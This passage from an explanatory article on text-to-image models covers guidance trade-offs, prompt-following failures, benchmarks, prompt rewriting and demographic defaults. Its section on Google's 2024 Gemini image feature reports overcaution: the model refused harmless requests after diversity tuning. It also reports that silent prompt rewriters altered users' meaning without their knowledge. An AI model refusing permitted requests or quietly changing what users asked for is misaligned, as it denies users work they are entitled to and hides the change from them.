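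The red bicycle is simple enough to solve exactly. Let $v$ be the variance of the noise in $x$ at some point in the sampling. The two densities then have variances $1+v$ and $4+v$, and a sampler that adds no fresh noise follows the equation

$$\frac{dx}{dv} = \frac{3(x-1)}{2(1+v)} - \frac{x}{4+v}$$

from a very large $v$ down to 0. If it starts from a random draw $z$ from a standard bell curve, it ends at $x = 1.5 + 0.25z$. Without guidance it would end at $1 + z$. The mean is now 1.5 instead of the intended 1.2, and the variance is about 0.06 instead of 0.4. A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, like the one from Ho and colleagues, comes closer in the limit of many small steps, with a mean of 1.31 and a variance of 0.27. In this example, both samplers exaggerate more than the tilted density does.

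In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a more complex case, in which the pictures for a prompt fall into several clusters. Guidance magnifies whatever sets each cluster apart from the average picture, which explains why guided pictures look exaggerated. It also draws the samples towards a single point, which explains why they look alike. That point is the picture the sampler makes when it starts from a grid of zeros instead of random noise, and in the bicycle example it is 1.5. They also showed that this collapse has a limit, and they observed both effects in large image models.

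### The measured trade-off

Ho and Salimans measured the effect on small ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Besides FID they used the Inception score, which is high when a classifier can confidently name what each picture shows. These are their results for a network that saw a blank in place of the label 10 percent of the time:

| Guidance weight | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
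|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 1.80 | 53.7 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170.1 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 225.5 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260.2 |

A little guidance improves both scores. A perfect learner would already match the data and could not improve on both, so the gain must come from suppressing the network's mistakes. Weaker models can gain much more. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a guidance weight of 1.5 improved the FID of DiT-XL/2, an early diffusion transformer, from 9.62 to 2.27. Raising the weight past its best value makes pictures easier to recognise but less like the data as a whole.

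People who make pictures from text often go well past that point. Podell and colleagues, for example, used a weight of 8 for their Stable Diffusion XL sample pictures. Stein and colleagues' data may explain why strong guidance appeals to people. DiT-XL/2 fooled human judges more often with a weight of 4 than with 1.5, although its pictures within each category were visibly more alike. Someone who sees one picture at a time gets the benefit of guidance without noticing the loss of variety, but users who ask for four versions of a picture notice it because they get nearly the same one four times. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found such a loss in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when the weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

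Strong guidance also harms colour. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in their strongly guided pictures, at a weight of 4 on the scale used here. This fits the bicycle example, since if a prompt makes a picture somewhat redder or brighter, guidance makes it redder or brighter still. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, trace the effect to the broad areas of colour and brightness in a picture, where small excesses build up from step to step. Oversaturation is part of what people now call the "AI look".

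### Remedies and their limit

Song and Lai detect where the excess builds up and weaken those parts of the signal. They report fewer oversaturated pictures with several versions of Stable Diffusion, from 2.1 to 3.5.

Other remedies vary the weight during sampling. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that strong guidance reduces the variety of whole compositions in the early steps and of details in the late steps. For one prompt about a futuristic city, strong late guidance produced almost the same flying cars every time, whereas a constant weight left their shapes and positions more varied. The paper therefore proposes a schedule that is weak at the start and end of sampling and strong in the middle. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) works towards the same goal by calculating what a given schedule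 will produce. *Initialization is Half the Battle* selects the starting noise instead of changing the schedule, which increased variety at every weight tested.

Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, asked how far such remedies can go. They measure how strongly the model's own two predictions tie a picture to its prompt, and how far guidance moves the pictures from the model's unguided distribution for that prompt. At any given noise level, the tilted density achieves the strongest tie to the prompt for a given departure from that distribution, and each further gain requires a larger additional departure. In their experiments on several widely used models, standard guidance fell short of this limit, and some alternatives did better. Samplers can therefore still improve, but none can strengthen the prompt's effect without some departure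 from the unguided distribution.

Metzer and colleagues call this departure from the unguided distribution a loss of naturalness. Users may not see it as a loss, because the unguided distribution is the model's copy of its captioned training pictures. The formula measures the same kind of departure when a sampler turns cluttered snapshots into clean portraits as when it turns every bicycle bright red, even though people like the first change and dislike the second. To distinguish the two, developers need to ask people which pictures they prefer.

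## Why requested objects, colours and numbers go wrong

Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence, but it can only amplify the difference the prompt already makes to the network's guesses. If "a red cube on a blue sphere" changes those guesses in nearly the same way as "a blue cube on a red sphere", a higher guidance weight produces vivid cubes and spheres that may still have the wrong colours. Such failures were notorious in 2022. The leading systems now rarely get such a short prompt wrong, but they still fail to follow parts of longer ones.

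The prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere, no shadows" names two objects, two colours, a relation and an exclusion. A system like the first Stable Diffusion can lose these at different points as it turns the prompt into a picture.

### What web captions leave out

The network learns what words mean from its training captions, and captions on the web rarely use "on" or "three" to describe a picture. A shop selling toy blocks gives the brand and age range, but not that the red block is on top of the blue one. According to *Paper Summary #12* (2024), a blog post about the DALL-E 3 paper, captions in image datasets tend to omit the positions and number of objects, their colours and sizes, and any text in the picture. They also leave out details that seem obvious, such as the sink in a kitchen.

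These gaps weaken the training signal. Learning to use the word "three" lowers the network's loss only on pictures whose captions contain it, and in some of those captions the word doesn't count objects in the picture, as in "three-star hotel". A caption containing "bicycle", by contrast, usually belongs to a picture of a bicycle, so the network gets plenty of training on objects but little on their number or position.

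### A text encoder that keeps words better than relations

DALL-E 2 and the first Stable Diffusion both used CLIP to encode the prompt. CLIP was trained to match each picture to its own caption in a large batch. For a picture of a red cube on a blue sphere, most of the other captions described something else, such as a wedding or a tractor, so the words "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" were enough to find the right one. The arrangement of those words would have mattered only if the same batch had also contained "a blue cube on a red sphere", which almost never happened.

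*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus and Davis, 2022) cites Winoground, a test in which a program must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order. CLIP did no better than chance. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) suggests a reason. CLIP receives word order only as numbers added to each word's vector, and a dozen or so later layers can easily drown out that signal.

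DALL-E 2 was especially prone to mixing up objects' properties because its first stage turns the whole prompt into a single image embedding. Ramesh and colleagues reported that it could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue cube. When its decoder reconstructed existing pictures from their embeddings alone, it often swapped properties between objects. The researchers suspected that a CLIP embedding records which properties occur in a picture without linking each one to its object.

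Details can also be lost simply because a prompt is too long. CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *GenEval 2*), and systems that use it cut off the rest.

### How a colour reaches the wrong object

Stable Diffusion passes a vector for every word to the denoising network, so it doesn't have to compress the prompt into one embedding. But cross-attention still has to apply each colour in the right place. Suppose at one position in the emerging sphere, the scaled products of query and key are 2.0 for "sphere", 1.2 for "blue", 1.0 for "red" and 0.5 for "cube". The softmax turns them into weights of 0.49, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.11. This position receives almost as much "red" as "blue", so the sphere may come out purple or partly red.

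A good text encoder can help by mixing "red" into the vector for "cube", so that any position drawing on "cube" also gets the colour. If the encoder does this poorly, the denoising network has to match each colour to its object. That is hardest in the early steps, when static covers the picture and no position clearly belongs to either object.

### Numbers and exclusions

Counting is difficult for a related reason. The network works on all parts of the picture at once, and no component counts the objects. Every position receives the same vector for "three", and whether three apples or four appear depends on how the first vague shapes develop. The network can learn what groups of two or three typically look like, but seven objects can be arranged in many more ways, and captions rarely give the number.

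The end of the prompt, "no shadows", can make shadows more likely. Captions describe what is in a picture, so in training the word "shadows" mostly accompanied pictures with shadows. Unless the encoder captures how "no" changes the meaning of "shadows", the prompt steers the model toward shadows, and guidance strengthens this effect.

Many programs built on Stable Diffusion therefore offer a second text box for a negative prompt, $n$. The sampler uses it in place of the blank in the guidance formula:

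$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, n) + \gamma\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, n)\right)$$

If $y$ is "a red cube on a blue sphere" and $n$ is "shadows", every step moves the picture away from those that fit the caption "shadows". This uses the network's tendency to the user's benefit, but it doesn't guarantee that no shadow remains.

### Tests of DALL-E 2 in 2022

Conwell and Ullman measured how often DALL-E 2 got relations right. They combined 15 relations at random with 12 objects and characters to make 75 short prompts. Eight of the relations were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". DALL-E 2 made 18 pictures for each prompt, 1,350 in all. In an online study, 169 participants viewed the pictures in grids of 18 and selected every one that matched the prompt.

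On average, participants accepted a picture 22.2 percent of the time. The rate was 16.9 percent for physical relations and 28.4 percent for relations with an agent, perhaps because people are generous about what counts as "helping". "Touching" had the highest average of any relation, 42 percent, but the rate was 87 percent for "a child touching a bowl" and 11 percent for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman conclude that many of its successes came from familiar combinations in the training pictures rather than from a general understanding of the relation.

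Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, studied how a word's meaning can appear in a picture where it doesn't belong. They wrote 17 prompts containing a word with two senses, such as "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", and made 12 pictures from each. About 80 percent of the pictures showed both senses, which for this prompt meant the animal and a baseball bat. They used six more prompts to test whether a property of one object spreads to another. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish every time, while the control prompt, "a fish and an ingot", never did. Overall, the property spread in 97.2 percent of pictures from the six prompts, compared with 15.2 percent from the controls.

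Rassin and colleagues chose their prompts to provoke these errors, so the rates don't show how common the errors were in ordinary use, but the controls show that the extra word caused them. One prompt produced the effect even without the ambiguous word "crane". "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" gave pictures with both a bird and a construction crane. The mixing therefore seems to happen among meanings, after the system has encoded the words. More specific wording usually prevented the mixing. For example, "a fruit bat" gave only the animal.

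### Better captions

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 addressed the caption problem in 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues blamed noisy and inaccurate captions for models ignoring words and confusing meanings. They trained a captioner, a network that generates a description of a picture one token at a time, and used it to relabel the training images in much more detail. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI first trained three experimental models, one each on human captions, short synthetic captions and detailed synthetic captions. Betker and colleagues report that detailed captions substantially improved how well models follow prompts. For DALL-E 3 itself, 95 percent of the captions were synthetic.

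An outside test supports them. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, tested DALL-E 3 on Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts, after rewording 25 that its content filter would have affected. They also made sure it used each prompt exactly as written, because OpenAI's software sometimes has a language model revise prompts first. DALL-E 3 did better on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", average agreement rose from below 40 percent to above 80 percent. The two systems differ in more than their captions, so the comparison doesn't show that the captions caused the whole gain.

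Fu and colleagues then swapped the roles, changing "a tiger chasing a rabbit" to "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Agreement dropped clearly for "chasing", "in" and "on", but hardly at all for "near" and "touching", where a swap doesn't change the meaning. Agreement was also low for most prompts with two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Better captions had made relations much more reliable, but DALL-E 3 still relied on familiar scenes.

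Synthetic captions also pass on the captioner's mistakes. If it miscounts the apples in a picture, the image model learns from the wrong number.

### Language models as text encoders

Replacing CLIP with a language model is meant to reduce the loss of word order. Predicting text requires tracking who does what to whom, so a language model's vectors should preserve relations better. The Imagen paper's results favoured this change, and most later systems adopted some form of it. FLUX.1 combines CLIP with a T5 model, while Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from Qwen-VL, a vision-language model (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026, *UniEvo-VL*).

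Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity and Beyond*, compared six models on GenEval, a set of 553 short prompts whose pictures a program marks automatically. The table gives the percentage that the program accepted:

| Model | Text encoder | Two objects, each with its own colour | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP | 21.0 | 10.5 | 40.9 |
| PixArt-α | T5-XXL | 9.3 | 6.8 | 43.8 |
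| FLUX.1 dev | CLIP and Flan-T5-XXL | 47.0 | 18.5 | 71.6 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | CLIP and Flan-T5-XXL | 50.5 | 26.3 | 59.7 |
| Infinity-2B | Flan-T5-XL | 59.0 | 27.0 | 59.7 |
| Infinity-8B | Flan-T5-XL | 76.5 | 57.8 | 77.8 |

Using a language model as the text encoder doesn't guarantee that a picture will match its prompt. PixArt-α uses one but still put colours on the wrong objects more often than Stable Diffusion XL, though its image model is also much smaller. The two Infinity models, which generate pictures autoregressively, share an encoder, but the larger one was more than twice as good at positioning objects. These results suggest that once the encoder is good, the main limit is how well the image model can use its output.

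### Planning and checking

Before drawing, many systems now also have a language model rewrite the prompt as a longer description, similar to the detailed captions used in training. The rewriter can spell out that the cube rests on top of the sphere and that the light is flat, but it also adds details the user never stated. In a human evaluation by Kamath and colleagues, rewriting raised the share of FLUX.1 dev's GenEval pictures that matched the original prompt from 73.1 to 95.3 percent.

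*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements, makes a picture, and checks it against each requirement separately, mostly with an object detector and similar tools. If a colour or number is wrong, it usually uses an editing model to fix that detail. If the layout is wrong, it makes a new picture. For an exclusion, it looks for the forbidden object and uses the editing model to remove any it finds, so the image model receives a positive instruction instead of a "no".

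On GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval, this raised the score of a small FLUX.2 model from 34.2 to 71.5. Accuracy on counts rose from 57.6 to 85.0 percent, but accuracy on verbs such as "chasing" rose only from 37.6 to 41.6 percent. The method ran the image model an average of 13.6 times per prompt, which took almost three minutes instead of four seconds. On 600 more natural prompts, accuracy rose only from 81.1 to 83.3 percent, which could be chance. Volunteers who compared pictures for another 200 prompts showed no clear preference for the checked ones. Mun and colleagues built their checks around requirements like those in GenEval 2, which probably explains part of the large gain there.

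Wu and colleagues try to build such corrections into the image model. A vision-language model criticises a picture and revises the prompt, and the image model then learns to follow the same denoising steps from the original prompt as it would from the revised one. With this training, Qwen-Image-2512's score on GenEval rose from 0.747 to 0.808. Its score on GenEval 2 did not improve at first, but rose from 32.6 to 35.1 when the training kept only revisions that had produced an acceptable picture.

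### A test that current models have outgrown

GenEval's prompts specify one or two objects, a colour, a number from two to four, or a simple position. Its program finds the objects with a detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs and identifies their colours with CLIP. It works out positions from the boxes the detector draws, so a picture that correctly shows a suitcase under a table can fail because the two boxes overlap too much.

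When GenEval came out in 2023, its program agreed with people on 83 percent of pictures. To test how well it still worked, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments on pictures from eight models. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, the automatic and human scores differed by about three points or less. For Google's Nano Banana, they differed by 17.7 points, with 75.4 percent from the program and 93.1 percent from people. Newer pictures look less like COCO photographs, for example in their camera angles, and the detector more often misses what they show. With rewritten prompts, all four leading models in the study scored at least 94.8 percent with people, so GenEval can hardly separate them any more.

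Mun and colleagues found the same fault when they had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 of their own system's pictures that the GenEval program had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them, or 83.7 percent, to be correct, including a picture of a black teddy bear in which the program had found no teddy bear. The system had already checked these pictures, so the share of wrongly failed ones may be lower for ordinary, unchecked output. The audit also left out pictures that the program had passed. Like the human study, however, it suggests that a low GenEval score for a recent model may reflect the program's errors more than the model's.

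GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten requirements. An easy prompt is "two metal toys", while a hard one asks for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Human judges found that the best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, met 85.3 percent of the individual requirements but got only 35.8 percent of the prompts entirely right.

Most of this gap comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model meets each requirement with probability 0.853, independently of the others, it gets a prompt with three requirements right 62 percent of the time and one with ten right 20 percent of the time. The average over all eight prompt lengths is 38 percent, close to the measured 35.8 percent. But the leading models scored near zero on the longest prompts, rather than 20 percent, so each requirement also becomes harder to meet when there are many. Models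 have the most trouble with counts, positions and verbs. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99 percent of the time but placed them correctly only 60 percent of the time.

Kamath and colleagues replace the old program with a vision-language model that answers one question per requirement. The prompt's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the vision-language model gives to the right answers, so one clear failure pulls the whole score down. The method ranks image models much as people do but is more lenient. It gave Nano Banana 44.6 where people gave 31.0, so people would probably have accepted fewer of EPIC's pictures than its score of 71.5 suggests. GenEval 2's prompts contain no exclusions, and neither its scores nor GenEval's can show whether image models have learned to obey instructions such as "no shadows".

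### Checklists for long prompts

According to *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), leading models have little room left to improve at basic prompt following. GenEval results fit that claim, but people also write prompts far longer than GenEval's. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 310 difficult prompts selected from those that users submitted to Arena's public ranking between January and March 2026. The prompts average about 430 words, and many combine several objects with exact positions, styles and lettering.

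A language model breaks each prompt into about 30 yes/no questions and records which ones depend on others. A vision-language model then answers the questions about the picture. If the answer to a question is no, every question that depends on it also counts as no. The score is the share of questions that count as yes.

Suppose that a system responds to "a red cube on a blue sphere, no shadows" with a red ball on a blue sphere, without shadows. A careless judge might take the ball for the cube in the later questions:

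| Question | Depends on | Judged separately | With the dependency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cube? | – | No | No |
| 2. Is the cube red? | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3. Is there a sphere? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the sphere blue? | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Is the cube on the sphere? | 1, 3 | Yes | No |
| 6. Is the picture free of shadows? | – | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 5/6 = 0.83 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The rule removes credit for the colour and position of a cube that doesn't exist. Ban and colleagues also use the checklist as a training reward. These are their results for 11 commercial systems, with each system's place in Arena's ranking at the time:

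| System | Checklist score | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.855 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 14 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 42 |

Even the best system scored only 0.855, which with 30 questions per prompt is four or five missed requirements in a typical picture. The scores depend somewhat on which language model writes the questions. When a different model wrote them, all scores fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but no system moved by more than one place in the ranking.

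In Ban and colleagues' table, the rank correlation between the public ranking and faithfulness is about 0.65, so systems that voters like tend to follow prompts better. This is a stronger link than Ban and colleagues suggest when they call the ranking a weak proxy for faithfulness. Recraft V4 and HunyuanImage 3.0 are the big exceptions, and someone who needs an exact layout would choose the wrong one of those two by relying on the votes.

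### The hardest prompts

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) contains 801 prompts, written with the help of AI, that are made hard through precision instead of length. One is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture must first pass easy questions, such as whether it shows many dice. For most of the hard questions, a vision-language model marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die, and ordinary code does the counting. The program drops a task if it can't mark the evidence reliably, so the models aren't all scored on exactly the same tasks.

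The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every hard requirement. Nano Banana Pro led the image models with 23.9%. Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 15.1%, GPT Image 2.5 14.9% and Nano Banana 2 12.4%. OpenAI's models have improved quickly from GPT Image 1, a 2025 model that scored 5.2%.

GPT-6 Astra, a language model, beat them all with a score of 40.5. It writes a web page whose program draws the picture. A loop that runs 23 times draws exactly 23 dice, which probably explains much of the model's lead in tasks about quantity and precision, where it scored 40.8 and Nano Banana Pro scored 17.1. Its pictures were less attractive.

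Planning closed much of this gap for an ordinary image model. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT Image 2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, whereas PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for rewriting, brought almost no gain. The score rose most, from 6.5 to 55.8, on tasks where the picture depends on a calculation, as with the dice. A rewriter can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and list them in the prompt. But on tasks about space and perspective, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, so a more explicit description didn't help the image model put things in the right place.

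## What the prompt leaves unsaid

The picture of a racing bike matched the shop owner's prompt but was useless for her leaflet, because she needed a child's bike and the prompt didn't say so. Researchers call a prompt underspecified when many different pictures fit it. Every prompt is underspecified to some degree, since no description of reasonable length covers everything in a scene.

### Open decisions in a short prompt

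Suppose two people type "a knight holding a rose in the ruins". One needs a cover for a romantic novel, and the other needs a card for a horror game.

| Open decision | Novel cover | Horror card |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | Young, helmet off | Visor down, no face visible |
| Rose | Fresh and red | Withered |
| Ruins | Overgrown abbey | Burnt-out castle |
| Viewpoint | Close, at eye level | Far away, from below |
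| Light | Warm evening sun | Cold moonlight |
| Medium | Watercolour | Photograph |
| Mood | Tender | Threatening |

Both pictures would get full marks on a faithfulness checklist, but neither person could use the other's, and a compromise would probably suit nobody.

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) describes where such gaps come from. People leave out what seems normal, such as that a person is wearing clothes. They use broad words like "toy", and they rarely mention the lens, the exposure time or the camera angle. Some details depend on the country, such as what counts as breakfast or which side of a car has the steering wheel. Others are implied by an action, such as the knife needed to cut a cake. Even the task can be unclear. "A painting of a horse" could mean a horse in a painterly style or a framed painting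 on a wall.

The number of options is enormous. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to recover users' preferences, lists 26 visual features, such as art style, framing and colour temperature, compiled with the help of five senior photographers. Each feature has between 2 and 15 possible values. The five broadest features alone allow 21,600 combinations, and all 26 allow more than two quintillion (a 2 followed by 18 zeros). Even this list leaves out details such as the knight's helmet and the state of the rose.

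### What models fill in

Where the prompt leaves something open, the model falls back on whatever usually went with those words in its training pictures. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, measured how narrow these defaults are. They had a language model write prompts that mention an object but leave its attributes open, including odd ones such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". Another program then answered questions about each picture, such as what shape the cookie was. If an attribute has $k$ possible values and value $i$ appears in a share $p_i$ of the pictures, its diversity score is

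$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The score is 0 if every picture has the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. With two possible shapes, a model that draws 98 percent round cookies and 2 percent square ones scores 0.14.

The average score across 100 everyday concepts ranged from 0.64 for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion to 0.47 for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 dev. Depending on the model, 39 to 56 percent of the attributes had a default, meaning at least 80 percent of the pictures showed the same value. For "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1 dev consistently drew a white princess in a dress and tiara.

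Rassin and colleagues traced the defaults of three early Stable Diffusion versions to their training captions. People seldom write that a cookie is round, so captions that mention a cookie without its shape mostly belong to pictures of round ones. In the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4, pictures with such captions scored 0.64 for diversity, and the model's pictures for the same captions scored 0.62. This finding doesn't explain why newer models produce less varied pictures. Strong guidance, which makes pictures more alike, may be one reason, but the 12 models differ in too many ways to tell.

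A low score isn't always a fault, since few people who ask for cookies want half of them to be square. A default is useful when most users would have chosen it anyway, but it does more harm when users want different things or when it determines what kind of person appears.

### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriters fill many of these gaps before the image model starts. In an example from *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the report on an open image model, a rewriter turned the prompt "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" into a detailed plan with a navy chalkboard background, three labelled sections, a shopping cart, a rocket and a footer. The resulting poster was far more coherent than without the rewrite. But the added details may not match what the user had in mind, and a teacher who wanted a bright poster with skateboards would still have to start again.

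Rewriting prompts raised the Boogu base model's overall score from 51.0 to 53.6 on the Chinese prompts of Qwen-Image-Bench, the test by Li and colleagues. Its creativity score rose most, from 48.6 to 56.7. Rewriting also helps when a prompt describes its subject indirectly, as in "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk", because the rewriter can identify the subject and name it.

Automatic prompt rewriting can work against users who already know what they want. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts at reproducing a target picture, with a bonus for the best results. Each person worked with DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 on a similarity scale based on CLIP, about a fifth of a standard deviation.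 Rewriting cut that lead by 58 percent, to 0.0069. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning of the prompts.

The task was hard for a rewriter, which had to add detail without seeing the target. The models also date from 2023, and today's rewriters are better. But the participants didn't know that a rewriter was changing their words, so they couldn't correct its changes.

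*Maestro* (2025), a paper on automatic prompt improvement, reports that a language model may judge a fantastical request illogical and "fix" it, and that these changes can build up over repeated revisions. Common checks don't catch every change that matters to the user. *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025), for example, counts a rewrite as drifting if it removes or contradicts a style stated in the prompt, but not if it adds a compatible one. Under this rule, a rewriter could put the novelist's knight in freezing fog and it wouldn't count as drift, because the prompt didn't mention the weather.

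*Boogu-Image-0.1* proposes that a rewriter should act as a translator and leave a clear prompt essentially unchanged, so that rewriting never makes the image worse. But in its own results on GenEval, whose prompts are short and clear, rewriting lowered the faster Boogu model's position score from 0.86 to 0.70, though it improved the counting and colour scores. Known errors in the GenEval program may account for part of the drop.

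### Defaults about people

Hutchinson and colleagues expected prompts such as "a boss addressing workers" to produce pictures of men, because a model fills in unstated details using correlations in its data. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations. They measured how far the pictures departed from an even split by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, excluding anything the prompt specified. The four models that use a language model to process the prompt produced pictures that matched the prompts better than the other four models' pictures did, but were also more skewed. Specifying one detail could make the others more stereotyped. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

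Part of the skew may come from the system prompt, fixed instructions that the developer gives the language model with every user's prompt. When Park and colleagues removed it, the text vectors for neutral prompts such as "a botanist" had weaker associations with gender. They also turned the vectors back into words, and the demographic details in those words matched the finished pictures 64 percent of the time. An even split isn't the right target for every occupation. The two groups of models also differ in other ways, so the system prompt experiment, which changed only one thing, is better evidence than a comparison between them.

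Developers can try to counter stereotypes by adding requests for diversity to prompts. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* with five models and prompts about five occupations. Some models produced more varied people, some shifted to unrealistically uniform ones, and the output of others barely changed.

### The Gemini case

Such a correction can fail, as Google's did publicly in 2024. In early February, Google added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot, using its Imagen 2 model, and switched them off within three weeks. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes public outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", according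 to Michigan Public (2024).

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. He said the tuning didn't allow for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range, and the model became so cautious that it refused harmless requests. He wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate picture. He didn't explain in the post whether the tuning changed the model, the users' prompts or both.

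The case for correcting defaults is that leaving them alone isn't neutral. If a model draws the same kind of botanist for millions of users, botanists who look different hardly ever appear, although no user asked for that. But a hidden correction can contradict the request, and the user has no way to see why.

Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, is meant to respect both. It has the language model look for likely stereotypes in each prompt and write new instructions that keep every stated attribute and vary only the unstated ones. This reduced the skew and lowered Qwen-Image's GenEval score only slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874. But the rule wouldn't be enough to prevent the Gemini failure. Neither "a Viking" nor "a botanist" states an ethnicity, so the system would also need historical knowledge to limit the variation for Vikings.

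Hutchinson and colleagues suggest answering an ambiguous prompt with a varied set of pictures, so that "a boss" produces pictures of many different people and the user can choose among them. They also suggest keeping the picture as vague as the prompt, for example by drawing a stick figure or showing the boss from behind. A product that returns a single detailed picture can do neither, and the details it adds may not be what the user wanted.

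### Expectations that go without saying

People who know the setting have firm expectations about much of what a prompt leaves unsaid. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding. The prompt doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but a picture without them looks wrong to people who know such weddings. The researchers call these expectations implicit, and those stated in the prompt explicit.

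One study used 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries to collect 3,637 pictures from four models. Three people with a background in the country concerned rated each picture. In 44 percent of the ratings, the picture fell short of what the rater expected. Of these failures, 50.3 percent involved only elements stated in the prompt, 31.2 percent only elements left implicit, and 17.9 percent both.

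Nayak and colleagues give the rate of missed expectations as 68 percent for explicit ones and 49 percent for implicit ones. These are shares of the failures, and some failures count toward both. Raters reported a problem with something in the prompt in about 30 percent of all ratings, and with something the prompt only implied in about 22 percent.

Raters in Japan and Iran mostly complained about implicit elements, such as missing rituals or the wrong dress, while about two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit ones. GPT-Image made the fewest errors, split about evenly between the two kinds. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 dev made mostly explicit errors. As models get better at following prompts, unstated expectations may therefore account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

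Raters from the same country often disagreed about how well a picture matched its prompt. Their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so nationality is only a rough guide to what a particular user expects.

Rewriting the prompt can help. Nayak and colleagues took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country and had a language model add the missing objects, family roles and setting. FLUX.1 dev's average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4. These scores came from an automatic judge whose ratings correlate only weakly with people's (0.30, compared with 0.38 between two people). Some of the gain may also come from choosing the lowest-scoring prompts. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on the same distinction and proposes a small model for scoring unstated cultural expectations, which developers could use in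 training.

### When users can't put it into words

A system can't infer from cultural knowledge whether the knight should be tender or threatening. The user knows, but may be unable to describe it. Someone can recognise the right light at a glance without having a word for it. Wang and colleagues call this the intention-expression gap, and users of their method only have to click.

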